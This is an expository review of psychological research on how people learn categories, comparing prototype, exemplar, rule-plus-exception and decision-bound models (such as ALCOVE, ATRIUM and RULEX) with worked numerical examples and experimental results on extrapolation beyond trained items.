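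These studies showed that people exaggerate, but not that they would prefer an item more extreme than any they had seen. In the closest earlier test, by Nosofsky in 1991, people instead judged familiar items more typical than new, more extreme ones. However, the familiar items had appeared especially often in training, which by itself makes an item seem more typical.

Silliman and Kurtz removed that confound. Their participants learned two categories of ten squares each, presented as versions of a hieroglyph from two cultures. One category was generally lighter, but the two overlapped in shade. Accuracy was only about 70% by the end of training. (Through a programming error, one training square never appeared and another appeared twice as often as intended.) In the final phase, people saw two squares from the same category and chose the more representative one. In the most important pairs,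 both squares were new and of medium size, but one had a shade within the trained range and the other a shade beyond it.

People strongly preferred the square beyond the range, by 54 to 11 in one category and 55 to 10 in the other. Uncertainty about which category the squares belonged to explains little of this preference, because people had classified both kinds very accurately.

In a second experiment, size distinguished the categories and the new squares were far more extreme. The trained squares had sides of 3.52 to 6.58 cm, while the extreme ones measured 0.5 cm and 16 cm. Of the 74 people who did better than chance by the end of training, 48 preferred the extreme square to one inside the trained range for the small category, and 54 did for the large one. Most people still preferred the extreme squares, but by smaller margins than before.

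### Fixed points, movable points and bounds

These results are hard to explain with models that store the trained items, or their average, and treat the items closest to those points as the most typical. Moving outward from the outermost trained square increases the distance to every stored point in the category, so typicality should fall. This holds for any gradient in which similarity decreases with distance.

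One could defend fixed points by arguing that people judge typicality by comparing the two categories. Suppose the model stores one member of category A at 0 and one of category B at 1, and measures A's share of the total similarity. If similarity falls with distance d as exp(−d), that share is 73% at both 0 and −1, because moving from 0 to −1 shrinks both similarities by the same proportion. If similarity follows the Gaussian exp(−d²), the share rises from 73% at 0 to 95% at −1. With the Gaussian, an item beyond the trained range can therefore be a better example of A than the stored member, even though moving away from that member reduces similarity to it.

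Silliman and Kurtz acknowledge that a Gaussian curve might let these models account for the result, but they did not simulate whether the same model would also fit how people classified the squares in training. Shepard's explanation for Gaussian curves, that people confuse very similar stimuli, would not help much here, since nobody is likely to confuse a 16 cm square with a 6 cm one. The comparison between the two categories also has to carry over to a question that mentioned only one of them. That is plausible after a hundred trials of telling them apart, but the experiment didn't test it.

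Another possibility is that the stored points move. In Davis and Love's model, each category has a single point that shifts in response to errors. The point has to stay close to the category's own members but away from the other category. If the categories are easy to tell apart, it stays near the average, but if they overlap, it can move past the outermost trained item. Typicality should then rise beyond the trained range, peak at the point, and fall again, much as pecking did in Hanson's birds.

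Finally, people may learn a decision bound, the line that separates the two categories, and judge an item more typical the further it is from that line, so typicality has no peak. This is why Silliman and Kurtz made the squares so extreme in their second experiment. If people use a bound, they should still prefer those squares, but if they use movable points, they might reject them as too unlike anything in the category.

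The overall preference for the extreme squares favours a bound, but Silliman and Kurtz see evidence for movable points in the difference between the two extremes. People preferred the 16 cm square to less extreme squares that were also outside the trained range, by 53 to 21 and 51 to 23. For the 0.5 cm square, the splits were 41 to 33 and 44 to 30, which could easily be due to chance. Silliman and Kurtz argue that a bound should make both extremes equally attractive, because each is the furthest square from the bound on its side, whereas each movable point can settle at its own distance.

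But a bound could produce this difference too. Halfway between the smallest and largest trained squares is about 5 cm, so a bound there would be 11 cm from the largest tested square and 4.5 cm from the smallest. If people perceive lengths roughly in proportion to centimetres, as Silliman and Kurtz suppose, and their preferences strengthen with distance from the bound, they should prefer the largest square more strongly than the smallest. Movable points could explain the overall preference just as easily if they had moved far enough.

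Testing a series of increasingly extreme squares would be more informative. A person who uses a bound should never start to prefer the less extreme square of a pair, while a person who uses a movable point should do so somewhere in the series. Researchers would need to look for that reversal in each person separately because, as Silliman and Kurtz note, some of their participants may have used bounds and others stored points.

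## Do people store averages, examples or boundaries?

A person who has learned to sort squares by size may have stored the average square in each category, the individual squares, or only the size that separates the two categories. Psychologists have written mathematical models of each possibility. The models often make similar predictions for items close to the training items, so telling the models apart there takes carefully designed categories. Their predictions can differ much more for items far from the training items.

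### Averages and examples

In a prototype model, the learner averages the members of each category and compares new items with those averages. Devraj, Griffiths and Zhang (2024), in *Reconciling categorization and memory via environmental statistics*, set the model out in three steps. The first is the distance d from an item to each prototype, which is Nosofsky's attention-weighted distance with r equal to 1. Similarity then falls exponentially with distance, s = exp(−c·d), where the sensitivity c does the same job as m in Shepard's law. The probability of answering A is A's share of the total similarity:

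P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

For example, suppose c is 1 and the prototypes lie on a single dimension, A's at 2 and B's at 6. An item at 3 is one unit from A's prototype and three from B's, so the model gives it an 88% chance of being classified as A.

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people don't need averages at all. In their theory, a new item brings similar stored examples to mind, and people judge it from those examples alone. Nosofsky extended the theory to dimensions that vary continuously, such as size, and the result is the generalised context model. It uses the same distance and similarity as above, but adds up the similarity to every stored member of a category:

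S(A) = Σ exp(−c·d(x, a)), over all members a of category A

P(A) = S(A) / (S(A) + S(B))

Many versions raise each sum to a power γ. A γ above 1 makes choices more decisive. For example, a γ of 3 turns a 65% chance of A into about 86%. In *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, Nosofsky also used summed similarity to explain how people recognise items they have seen before and how typical an item seems.

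The best-known evidence for averages came from patterns of dots. In the late 1960s, Michael Posner and Steven Keele made each prototype by scattering nine dots at random, then moved the dots to make distorted versions. People learned to sort the distortions of several prototypes without seeing the prototypes themselves. When tested afterwards, they classified the prototypes about as accurately as the distortions they had practised, and more accurately than other new distortions. In a later experiment, performance fell more on the practised patterns than on the prototypes after a week's delay.

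An exemplar model can produce these results without storing an average, because a prototype resembles all the patterns around it. Suppose the prototype is 0000, where each digit stands for a feature, and the learner has stored 1000, 0100, 0010 and 0001. Each mismatched feature multiplies similarity by 0.3. The unseen prototype has one mismatch with each stored item, so its summed similarity is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. A stored item matches itself and has two mismatches with each of the other three, so its sum is 1 + 3 × 0.09 = 1.27. A new item such as 1100 gets only 0.65. If memory blurs over a week so that each mismatch only halves similarity, the prototype's sum rises to 2.0, above the stored items' 1.75.

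Medin and Schaffer therefore needed categories for which the two theories make different predictions. Their best-known design, now usually called the 5-4 structure, has five items in one category and four in the other, each with four features:

| Category A | Category B |
|---|---|
| 1110 | 1100 |
| 1010 | 0110 |
| 1011 | 0001 |
| 1101 | 0000 |
| 0111 | |

The important comparison is between 1110 and 1010, which differ only in the second feature, where 1110 has the value that is more common in A. A prototype model therefore cannot predict that 1010 will be easier than 1110, however the learner distributes attention. But 1110 has two close neighbours in the wrong category, 1100 and 0110, whereas 1010 has two in its own category and none in the other. If each mismatch again multiplies similarity by 0.3, the exemplar model gives a 71% chance of classifying 1110 correctly and an 85% chance for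 1010. Medin and Schaffer's participants did find 1010 easier.

This is good evidence that people don't store averages for these categories, but the categories are poorly suited to averaging. The typical A would be 1111 and the typical B 0000, and three of the nine items (1010, 1100 and 0110) lie exactly halfway between them. *Investigating interactions between types of order in categorization* raises the further difficulty that two clear rules, each with exceptions, work equally well. A person can sort seven of the nine items correctly by looking only at the first feature, or only at the third.

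### Learning what to attend to

The generalised context model has attention weights, but it doesn't explain where they come from. ALCOVE, a network model that John Kruschke published in 1992, learns them from feedback. Each stored exemplar votes for each category, and the strength of its vote is its similarity to the current item multiplied by an association weight. After feedback, the association between an exemplar and a category changes by

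Δw = λ·(t − v)·s

where t is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the other, v is the category's total vote, s is the exemplar's similarity to the current item, and λ is the learning rate. The exemplars most like the current item change most, and learning stops when the votes reach their targets. The same errors also adjust attention, so dimensions that help to separate the categories gain weight.

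Psychologists often test such models on six problems that Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published in 1961. The problems use eight figures, which are squares or triangles, black or white, and large or small, and each problem is one of the six basic ways to divide them into two categories of four. Crump, McDonnell and Gureckis (2013, *Evaluating Amazon's Mechanical Turk as a Tool for Experimental Behavioral Research*) tested four of the problems online, and the table also shows how many people learned each one. To count as having learned a problem, people had to get 32 trials in a row right.

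| Type | What separates the categories | Learned it online |
|---|---|---|
| I | One feature, such as colour | 100% |
| II | A combination of two features, such as black triangles and white squares against the rest | 73% |
| III and V | One feature, with an exception in each category | Not tested in this experiment |
| IV | The majority of the three features | 56% |
| VI | All three features together, so that changing any one of them changes the category | 45% |

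In the classic results, people learn Type I fastest, then Type II, then Types III, IV and V at about the same speed, and Type VI slowest. If learning depended on similarity alone, Type IV would be easier than Type II. With equal attention to all features and a factor of 0.3 for each mismatch, the exemplar model classifies 65% of Type II items correctly and 72% of Type IV items. In Type II, however, the learner can ignore size. Moving that attention to shape and colour lowers the factor for a mismatch on either from 0.3 to about 0.16 and raises accuracy to 76%. Shifting attention doesn't bring this gain in Type IV, because all three features matter. A learner who ignores size completely should also give the same answer when a figure is far larger than any in training.

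Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, tested whether selective attention produces the advantage of Type II by using features that people find hard to attend to separately. If so, the advantage should disappear with these features. The 288 people they tested found Type II harder than Types III, IV and V, as exemplar models predict.

Other results suggest that attention is only part of the explanation. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, used patterned squares whose features were separable but less obvious than shape and colour. Average accuracy during training was 71% for Type II and 72% for Type IV. Kurtz then asked people to rate how similar the squares looked. If Type II learners had shifted attention to the two relevant features, matches on those features should have affected their ratings more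 than matches on the irrelevant one. But all three correlated with the ratings about equally, at 0.45, 0.40 and 0.42. A match on both relevant features at once correlated more strongly, at 0.62, so Kurtz suggests that people had recoded the two features as a combination.

Instructions also affect how quickly people learn Type II. In *A Cognitive Category-Learning Model of Rule Abstraction, Attention Learning, and Contextual Modulation*, Schlegelmilch, Wills and von Helversen describe a 2013 study by Kurtz, Levering and colleagues. People who were told to look for rules showed the classic order of difficulty, but people who weren't told this learned Type II at about the same speed as Types III, IV and V. That result was an average over two groups, one that did better on Type II than people typically did on Type IV, and another that did worse. ALCOVE could reproduce the two groups if people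 differed in how readily they learn to shift attention, but then Type I learners should also fall into two groups.

The online experiment by Crump and colleagues is consistent with this. Errors on Type II and Type IV fell at similar rates, although more people mastered Type II. Paying people more made no clear difference. When participants had to pass a quiz on the instructions and saw the classic figures instead, the results were closer to those from laboratories, but Type II was still harder than in the best-known laboratory replication.

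Two further findings count against the way ALCOVE learns attention. Snoddy and Kurtz, in *What does a dimension that predicts nothing do to human classification learning?*, added an irrelevant dimension with four values to the six problems. An exemplar model should learn to ignore it and do nearly as well as before, but people found the harder problems much more difficult. Eye-tracking studies that Schlegelmilch and colleagues cite also show that people keep changing where they look after they have stopped making errors. This second finding is a problem for ALCOVE only if a correct answer leaves nothing to correct, but in the formula above a person could answer correctly while v was still well short of t.

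### Changes during learning

People may also store different things at different times. Johansen and Palmeri (2002), in *Are there representational shifts during category learning?*, repeatedly tested individuals on new items as they learned. Early on, people generalised by a single dimension, as if using a simple rule. Later, they took several dimensions into account, as an exemplar model would predict.

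Group averages can mislead here, as they can with peak shift. Two of the untrained items in the 5-4 categories are 1001 and 0011. A person who goes by the first feature will call 1001 an A and 0011 a B, while a person who goes by the third feature will do the reverse. If half the group uses each rule, each item gets 50% A responses and the group looks undecided. Someone who compares the items with stored examples, attending equally to all features, should call each one an A with a probability of about 60% if each mismatch multiplies similarity by 0.3.

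*Costs and benefits of automatization in category learning of ill-defined rules* reanalysed three of Johansen and Palmeri's experiments with a statistical method for detecting hidden strategies, and confirmed that most participants moved from using rules to using examples. Johansen and Palmeri warn that this shift doesn't prove people have two separate systems. An exemplar model that puts all its attention on one dimension behaves much like a rule, so a single system could produce the shift by spreading its attention across more dimensions.

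In 1998, David Smith and John Paul Minda found a similar change from prototypes to exemplars. Their participants sorted 14 nonsense words, such as "gafuzi", into two categories. Each category contained six words that closely resembled its own prototype and one that closely resembled the other category's prototype. A prototype model fitted people's answers better at first, but an exemplar model fitted better later.

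These are not the only possibilities, because a learner could also average some members of a category and keep others separate. Vanpaemel and Navarro (2007), in *Representational Shifts During Category Learning*, divide each category into clusters and represent each cluster by its average. If cluster j has average m_j and contains n_j items, the category's summed similarity is

S(A) = Σ n_j·exp(−c·d(x, m_j))

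They weight each cluster by its share of the category's members, which gives the same result when the categories are equally large, as theirs were. A model with one cluster per category is a prototype model, and a model with one cluster per item is an exemplar model. Many groupings fall between these two, since seven items can be grouped in 877 ways.

Vanpaemel and Navarro fitted 49 of these models to data from the largest group of Smith and Minda's learners and found a gradual change. The pure prototype model fitted best in the first two of ten stages. The number of clusters in the best-fitting model then rose steadily, reaching 12 for the 14 words by the end. So the apparent jump from prototypes to exemplars came partly from comparing only the two extreme models.

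SUSTAIN, a model that Bradley Love, Douglas Medin and Todd Gureckis published in 2004, describes how learners could build such clusters. It starts with few clusters and adds one when its existing clusters give a wrong answer. Of the six problems, Type I needs two clusters, Type II needs four and Type VI needs eight, which helps to explain why Type VI takes longest to learn. In SUSTAIN, only the cluster that responds most strongly to an item determines the answer, whereas in Vanpaemel and Navarro's formula all the clusters contribute.

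Devraj and colleagues found the shift towards exemplars odd, because people forget individual items faster than the gist. They suspected the experiments had encouraged the shift. Each word in Smith and Minda's study kept appearing equally often, 40 times in all. In newspaper headlines, parents' speech and email, by contrast, a word becomes less likely to appear the longer it has been absent.

Devraj and colleagues tested both arrangements with 60 people each. When every word returned equally often, the exemplar model's advantage grew over time, as in the original study. In the other arrangement, a new word joined every 35 trials, appeared often at first, and then became rarer. The exemplar model's advantage shrank as time passed after each word was introduced, and accuracy fell from 92% to 81%. The exemplar model's fit also depended on how many words people had met, but the trend remained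 when the researchers held that number constant.

In a second experiment, the exemplar model's advantage grew with the number of exceptional words in the categories, and with no exceptions the two models fitted almost equally well. This makes sense because an average is enough to classify ordinary members but usually misclassifies exceptions.

Homa, Sterling and Trepel (1981), in *Limitations of exemplar-based generalization and the abstraction of categorical information*, concluded that people generalise from examples only when they have little experience of a category and take the test immediately. Smith and Minda's learners instead relied more on examples with practice. The two findings may be compatible, because experience can mean meeting many different members of a category or meeting the same few repeatedly. Meeting many different members gives learners a better average, while repetition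 makes individual members easier to remember.

*Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* reports that people use rules when items are easily confused and exemplars when the items are easy to tell apart. It suggests that learners may begin with rules and turn to exemplars once they have found features that distinguish the items.

Researchers also compare the models using brain imaging, by looking for regions where activity follows the quantities that each model computes. Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020), in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, found signs of both kinds of representation in different regions during learning, but only of prototypes in the final test. The prototype signals were in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and in the front part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory.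 Blank and Bayer (2022), in *Functional imaging analyses reveal prototype and exemplar representations in a perceptual single-category task*, used dot patterns and linked the hippocampus to exemplars. Both studies found signs of both representations, which supports the view that people can use either. But they linked the hippocampus to different ones, so the location of a signal does not yet reliably show which one a person is using.

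### Boundaries

In a decision-bound model, the learner doesn't compare items with stored points but divides the space into regions and notes which region an item falls in. Errors occur because perception is noisy. If category A lies below a bound b on one dimension, then

P(A) = Φ((b − x)/σ)

where σ is the amount of noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the chance that the item seems to fall below the bound. The chance is 50% at the bound, and at one σ above it the chance of A is 16%. With two dimensions the bound is a line or a curve, and x − b becomes the distance from it.

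Prototype models also imply a bound, because an item equally similar to both prototypes has a 50% chance of either answer. If similarity is Gaussian, exp(−c·d²), where d is the item's distance from a prototype, prototype and bound models are almost impossible to tell apart. On one dimension, the log odds of A over B are then a linear function of the item's position, so the prototype model, much like a bound model, predicts more consistent answers farther from the midpoint between the prototypes.

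Fitting models to people's answers can give misleading results if researchers consider too few models. Donkin, Dunn, Nosofsky and colleagues (2015) fitted 27 models to data from an information-integration task, in which people have to combine dimensions. Their conclusions about people's strategies changed markedly with the range of models they considered. Testing people on untrained items without feedback made the models easier to distinguish.

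Many of the classic designs are poor tests of extrapolation. All eight figures in the six problems appear in training, so none is left for a transfer phase. The 5-4 structure leaves seven untrained items, which lie outside the convex hull of the trained ones because no corner of a cube is an average of other corners. But each feature has only two values, so no item can fall outside the trained range on any feature.

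### Predictions beyond the trained range

The models can make very different predictions even when items vary on only one dimension. Suppose category A has members at 1, 2 and 3 and an exception at 8, category B has members at 5, 6 and 7, and a learner has to classify a new item at 10.

For the exemplar model with exponential similarity and a sensitivity of 1, the summed similarities are

S(A) = e⁻⁹ + e⁻⁸ + e⁻⁷ + e⁻² ≈ 0.137

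S(B) = e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁴ + e⁻³ ≈ 0.075

so the chance of A is 0.137/(0.137 + 0.075), or about 65%. Nearly all of A's similarity comes from the exception. The table gives the chance of answering A at 10 and at two other points, according to several models.

| Model | Item at 8 (trained as A) | Item at 10 | Item at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes at 3.5 and 6, exponential similarity | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Exemplars, exponential similarity | 65% | 65% | 65% |
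| Exemplars, Gaussian similarity | 72% | 99% | over 99% |
| Clusters at 2 and 8 for A and at 6 for B, exponential similarity | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Exemplars, exponential similarity, ALCOVE's choice rule | 91% | 58% | 51% |
| Bound at 4, noise of 1 | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

With exponential similarity, each step outward reduces all similarities by the same proportion. The exemplar model therefore gives the same answer for every item beyond 8, and the prototype and cluster models also level off. With Gaussian similarity, the nearest stored item has more and more influence as the test item moves outward. A test item at 8 is 2.7 times as similar to the exception at 8 as to the B at 7, and a test item at 10 is 148 times as similar to the exception.

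ALCOVE's choice rule uses the difference between the votes instead of their ratio: P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−φ·(v_A − v_B))). The table assumes that φ is 5 and that each exemplar adds only to its own category's vote, with a weight of 1. Far from the training items, both votes approach zero, so their difference does too and the model guesses. The same stored examples can therefore produce a steady preference, growing certainty or a guess, depending on the shape of the similarity curve and the choice rule. An experiment that rules out one of these predictions doesn't necessarily rule out stored examples.

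In the exponential exemplar model, the chance of answering A is the same at 8 and at every point beyond it. Changing the sensitivity changes that chance, from 86% with a sensitivity of 2 to 49% with a sensitivity of 0.5, but it stays constant beyond 8. This is also true when the sums are raised to a power γ. The model therefore predicts that a person who has learned that the exception at 8 is an A will call 10 an A just as often as 8.

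The prototype model and the single-bound model predict the opposite for 10, but they also get the exception wrong. A bound model can get the exception right by adding a second bound at 7.5 and assigning everything above it to A. With the same noise, the chance of A is then 69% at 8 and 99% at 10, almost the same as for the exemplar model with Gaussian similarity.

With the settings used here, none of these models predicts that a person would call 8 an A and then confidently call 10 a B. But we should expect those answers from someone who has learned "above 4 is B" and remembers 8 as a lone exception. RULEX and ATRIUM, two models that combine rules with memory for particular items, allow for them.

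## Do people extend a rule when the nearest known example contradicts it?

A person learns that items above 4 belong to category B, except for one at 8, which belongs to A. For a new item at 10, the rule favours B, but the nearest known example favours A. If people answer B, they seem to have learned something besides the examples. Between 1998 and 2008, psychologists argued about whether people do this and what it would prove.

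### The first experiments

Erickson and Kruschke (1996), in *Learning of Categories Composed of Rules and Exceptions*, describe training in which most items follow a simple rule on one dimension. Two others break the rule, and each has its own label, so people have to memorise them. The most extreme values of both dimensions never appear in training, so test items with those values require extrapolation in the range sense. People classified such items by the rule, even those that most resembled an exception.

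The pair's full study, published in 1998, used rectangles of ten heights, with a short vertical line near the bottom in one of ten positions. For some participants, shorter rectangles belonged to one category and taller ones to another. For the rest, the rule depended on the position of the line. The task was hard, so the screen also displayed the exact height and position as numbers. Training lasted 406 trials, in blocks of 14. Each block showed ten rule-following rectangles once each and the two exceptions twice each.

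The key test in the transfer phase compared two untrained rectangles that were equally far from the rule's boundary, one of them closer to an exception. If people relied on stored examples, they should have given the exception's label more often to the closer rectangle. They gave it to the closer one 11% of the time and to the other 10% of the time. Guessing among the four labels would have produced 25%.

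An exemplar model can reproduce this one result if it assumes that people attend almost entirely to the dimension in the rule, because differences on the other dimension then hardly matter. Erickson and Kruschke therefore compared models on the answers to all the transfer items. When Robert Nosofsky and Mark Johansen later repeated the comparison, an exemplar model with adjustable attention accounted for 89.9% of the variance, while Erickson and Kruschke's own model, ATRIUM, accounted for 97.7%. Both figures cover only the 62 of 187 participants whom Erickson and Kruschke selected for the modelling, based on their accuracy and the strategies they reported.

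### Two ways to combine rules with exceptions

ATRIUM stands for "Attention to Rules and Instances in a Unified Model", and Kruschke and Erickson (1994), in *Learning of rules that have high-frequency exceptions*, presented an earlier version of it. It contains a rule module, which applies a boundary on a single dimension, and an exemplar module, which is a version of ALCOVE. Both modules classify every item, and a gate combines their answers:

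P(A) = g·P_exemplar(A) + (1 − g)·P_rule(A)

The weight g lies between 0 and 1 and varies by item. The gate takes its input from the stored exemplars, so g can be high near an exception and low elsewhere. The model learns from its errors through feedback, which changes each module in proportion to how much it contributed to the answer (LaShell, 2010, *What's in a Rule*). As a result, the rule module comes to handle the ordinary items and the exemplar module specialises in the exceptions.

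In the earlier example, A is at 1, 2, 3 and 8, and B is at 5, 6 and 7. A gate that responds only to the exception at 8 could be g = 1/(1 + exp(3 − 6s)), where s is the item's similarity to the exception. At 8, s is 1 and g is 0.95, so the answer depends mostly on the exemplar module. At 10, s is 0.14 and g is 0.10, so the answer depends mostly on the rule. The chance of answering A drops from 86% at 8 to 6% at 10, while in the plain exemplar model it is 65% at both. The gate causes this drop because it depends only on the item's similarity to the exception.

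In a second experiment, Erickson and Kruschke varied how often each item appeared. People generalised the rule more robustly when they had seen its examples more often, which a rule without any memory for examples can't explain. Their accuracy on the exceptions followed an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first and then rapidly. ATRIUM reproduced this shape but ALCOVE did not. A plausible reason is that ATRIUM's exemplar module learns little until the gate gives it more weight.

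Nosofsky, Thomas Palmeri and Stephen McKinley published the RULEX ("rule plus exception") model in 1994. In this model, a learner looks for a perfect rule on one dimension, then settles for an imperfect one if it is accurate enough, and otherwise tries combinations of dimensions. The learner then memorises items that the rule gets wrong. In the 5-4 categories, for example, a learner might adopt the rule that a 1 on the first feature means A, which leaves two exceptions, 0111 in A and 1100 in B.

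A learner can remember only part of each exception and still classify all nine training items correctly. For example, they could remember 0111 as "0, anything, 1, 1" and shorten 1100 in a similar way. But the untrained item 0011 also fits "0, anything, 1, 1", so this learner will call it an A, while someone who uses the same rule but remembers all of 0111 will call it a B.

Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998), in *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces*, extended RULEX to dimensions such as size and angle. A rule becomes a boundary at right angles to one of the axes, or a pair of boundaries with one category between them. The chance that the model uses its stored exceptions depends on how similar the new item is to them, because requiring an exact match would be too strict. Someone who remembers a 5 mm circle with a line at 46 degrees as an exception will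 probably treat a 5.1 mm circle with a line at 46.3 degrees the same way.

Nosofsky and colleagues tested such circles in 1989 and found that stored examples explained people's answers better than a simple rule did. The new version of RULEX explained them better still. Nosofsky and Palmeri also point to memory tests in which people recognised exceptions especially well. But they consider RULEX incomplete and want to combine it with a fuller memory for examples. The continuous version describes only what people know at the end of training, not how they learned it.

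In both ATRIUM and RULEX, an exception has less influence on items that are less similar to it. The 1998 result therefore supports the idea that people combine rules with remembered exceptions, but it does not show which model is better.

### A reply without rules

Nosofsky had developed the generalised context model and helped create RULEX. In 2000, Nosofsky and Johansen defended the exemplar approach against the 1998 study. They suspected that people had stored the numbers on the screen together with the rectangles. If so, two rectangles could differ in ways that height and line position didn't capture. Exemplar models that included the numbers fitted the data almost as well as ATRIUM, but only with assumptions, made after the fact, about how people represented the numbers. Nosofsky and Johansen therefore repeated the experiment without the numbers.

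Of 156 students, 96 reached at least 60% accuracy on both the rule-following items and the exceptions by the end of training. The table compares their results with the 1998 results.

| | With numbers (1998) | Without numbers (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the exception's label for the rectangle closer to an exception | 11% | 34% |
| Chose the exception's label for the other rectangle | 10% | 4% |
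| Variance explained by the exemplar model | 89.9% | 97.3% |
| Variance explained by ATRIUM | 97.7% | 98.5% |

Without the numbers, people were much more likely to extend the exception to a rectangle closer to it. The exemplar model also fitted nearly as well as ATRIUM, although it had only three adjustable parameters and ATRIUM had eight. These results removed much of the support the 1998 experiment had given to a separate rule module.

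It did not show that the numbers had distorted similarity, since they may only have made a rule easier to state. The experiments also differed in other ways. Nosofsky and Johansen gave people 30 seconds to answer instead of 6, offered a bonus to the best performers, and selected participants by accuracy alone. Even in their experiment, people gave the closer rectangle some other label two-thirds of the time. The 34% could mean that most people wavered, or that a third extended the exception consistently while the rest followed the rule.

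Nosofsky and Johansen also reconsidered the evidence for RULEX, which came from individual patterns of answers. In 1994, 227 people had learned the 5-4 categories and then classified the seven untrained items, for which there were 128 possible patterns of answers. The two most common patterns exactly matched a rule on the first feature (14% of people) and a rule on the third (13%). RULEX had predicted the spread of patterns reasonably well. The exemplar model had failed badly, but it had assumed that everyone attended to the features in the same way.

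Nosofsky and Johansen dropped that assumption. They divided the imagined learners into five groups. Four groups each gave about 95% of their attention to a different feature, and the fifth distributed its attention in the best way for the task. This exemplar model accounted for 88% of the variance in how common each pattern of answers was. ALCOVE reached 84% without any groups assigned in advance, because simulated learners who saw the items in different orders came to attend to different features. A pattern of answers that fits a rule therefore doesn't show that the person stored a rule.

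### Exceptions that reach less far

Erickson and Kruschke responded in 2002 with an experiment that left out the numbers. People again followed the rule for new items that most resembled an exception, so the numbers could not fully explain the 1998 result. The new result was again hard to explain with standard exemplar models.

In 2007, Paulo Rodrigues and Jaap Murre showed that exemplar models could produce rule-based answers even when the nearest example is an exception, provided that each stored example has its own parameters. In one version, each example has its own generalisation gradient, so an exception can have a steep gradient and affect only very similar items, while ordinary examples have shallow ones. In the other version, each example has its own attention weights.

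To try out the first idea on the earlier example, suppose the exception at 8 has a sensitivity of 3 and every other item stays at 1. The table gives the chance of answering A, with ATRIUM's gate set as before.

| Model | Item at 8 | Item at 10 | Item at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars with equal gradients, ratio of similarities | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| ATRIUM | 86% | 6% | 3% |
| Exemplars with a steep gradient for the exception, ratio of similarities | 65% | 5% | 2% |
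| Exemplars with a steep gradient for the exception, ALCOVE's choice rule | 91% | 41% | 49% |

With a steep gradient, the exemplar model behaves much like ATRIUM beyond the exception, even though it contains no rule. The choice rule also matters, as the last row shows. At 10, the total similarity is about 0.004 for A and 0.075 for B. B's is almost twenty times as large, but the difference is only 0.07, so a choice rule based on the difference chooses almost at random. Rodrigues and Murre found that their models worked only if the choice rule responded to small differences between values near zero.

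A model with separate attention weights can compare new rectangles with ordinary examples by height alone, but with the exception by both height and line position. Moving the line further from its position in the exception then makes a rectangle less similar to the exception without changing its similarity to the ordinary examples. The ordinary examples can therefore determine the answer however far the line moves, as a rule about height would.

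There is independent evidence that attention can vary in this way. In 1992, David Aha and Robert Goldstone trained people on categories that differed along one dimension in one part of the stimulus space and along another dimension elsewhere. When people classified new items, they used whichever dimension was relevant in that part of the space. An exemplar model with separate attention weights for different stimuli explained this better than the standard version.

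Rodrigues and Murre found that the version with separate attention weights fitted the 2002 data best overall. The version with separate gradients fitted slightly worse overall but came closer to the rule-like answers that had started the argument.

In *Rule-based extrapolation* (2008), Denton, Kruschke and Erickson then tested the modified exemplar model with a new experiment. People again extended the rule much as they had before. The modified model did not account for the data, and a model that combined rules with exemplars described them better. This result counts against Rodrigues and Murre's model, but it can't rule out every model that stores only examples, because other modifications are possible.

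Exemplar models lost much of their simplicity over the decade. The generalised context model had been attractive partly because it used one gradient and one set of attention weights for all the stored examples. If each example can have its own gradient and weights, the model can imitate a boundary in one part of the space and a remembered exception in another, but its defenders need to explain how people learn these settings. People might, for example, learn a steep gradient for any item whose neighbours have a different label, without noticing a rule. That would give the model predictions of its own, since an isolated exception should then affect a wider range of new items than one surrounded by rule-following neighbours.

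### Differences between people and between items

LaShell, whose doctoral supervisor was Erickson, later used a design that allowed for different strategies. In the first experiment, LaShell trained 99 students to classify rectangles by height and line position, and analysed the results of the 80 who learned well enough. The two exceptions initially lay among the rule-following rectangles, to encourage people to think of them as isolated cases. ALCOVE and ATRIUM make the same predictions for this arrangement. LaShell then moved the exceptions to the edge of the trained region and tested people on rectangles beyond them, where the models' predictions differ.

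LaShell grouped participants by their answers to the untrained items before fitting any models. In each of the four experiments, one group extended the rule and another extended the exceptions. The 34% in Nosofsky and Johansen's study may average over the same two groups. If so, no single model describes every participant.

The experiments also raised doubts about how ATRIUM and RULEX define rules. Both models were built around boundaries on single dimensions, used alone or in combination. LaShell found evidence that people can also use a diagonal boundary as a rule when both dimensions have the same units, as height and line position do. For example, a person could learn that a rectangle belongs to A if it is taller than it is wide. Researchers using a model limited to single-dimension boundaries could wrongly conclude that such a person relies on examples.

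*Does practice in category learning increase rule use or exemplar use* reports that both rules and examples influenced classification, in some conditions even within the same person. Examples mattered more when categories were small, when people had practised more, and when the test items resembled the training items. ATRIUM's gate should produce this last effect. Unlike Johansen and Palmeri's experiments, the study found no consistent shift from rules to examples with learning, so that shift may depend on the task.

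ATRIUM's gate may be too simple. In *Attentional Control in Categorisation*, Liusha He rebuilt ALCOVE, ATRIUM and two other models and tested them on categories that require different boundaries in different parts of the space. Only ATRIUM could handle these. But its gate reacts only to the current item, so it doesn't predict that people answer more slowly when they switch from one part of such a task to another, or that they benefit from time to prepare. Liusha He therefore proposed a model that adds a mechanism for switching between tasks.

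ATRIUM also doesn't explain where rules come from, because its rule modules are built in and learning only adjusts them. Schlegelmilch and colleagues try to explain this with a model called Category Abstraction Learning (CAL). In CAL, a learner who finds out that a small item belongs to A associates similar sizes with A and, by contrast, very different sizes with B. Repeating this on each dimension can produce a rule that covers sizes the learner has never seen. When the rule fails, the learner keeps it and learns when to suspend it. People differ in how strongly they make the contrast, which could explain why some extend a rule where others extend an exception.

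## What do people do in regions that no training example covers?

In the experiments on rules and exceptions, each new item was close to a known item that contradicted the rule. Other experiments leave a whole region without training examples, so people have to classify new items there using what they learned from examples elsewhere.

In the best-studied case, an experiment by Conaway and Kurtz, people learned two categories of squares. Alphas were small and dark or large and light, and Betas were large and dark. No training example was small and light. Nearly a third of people called the small, light squares Beta, even though the Alphas were closer to them. This answer completes an exclusive-or structure, in which the label depends on whether two features match.

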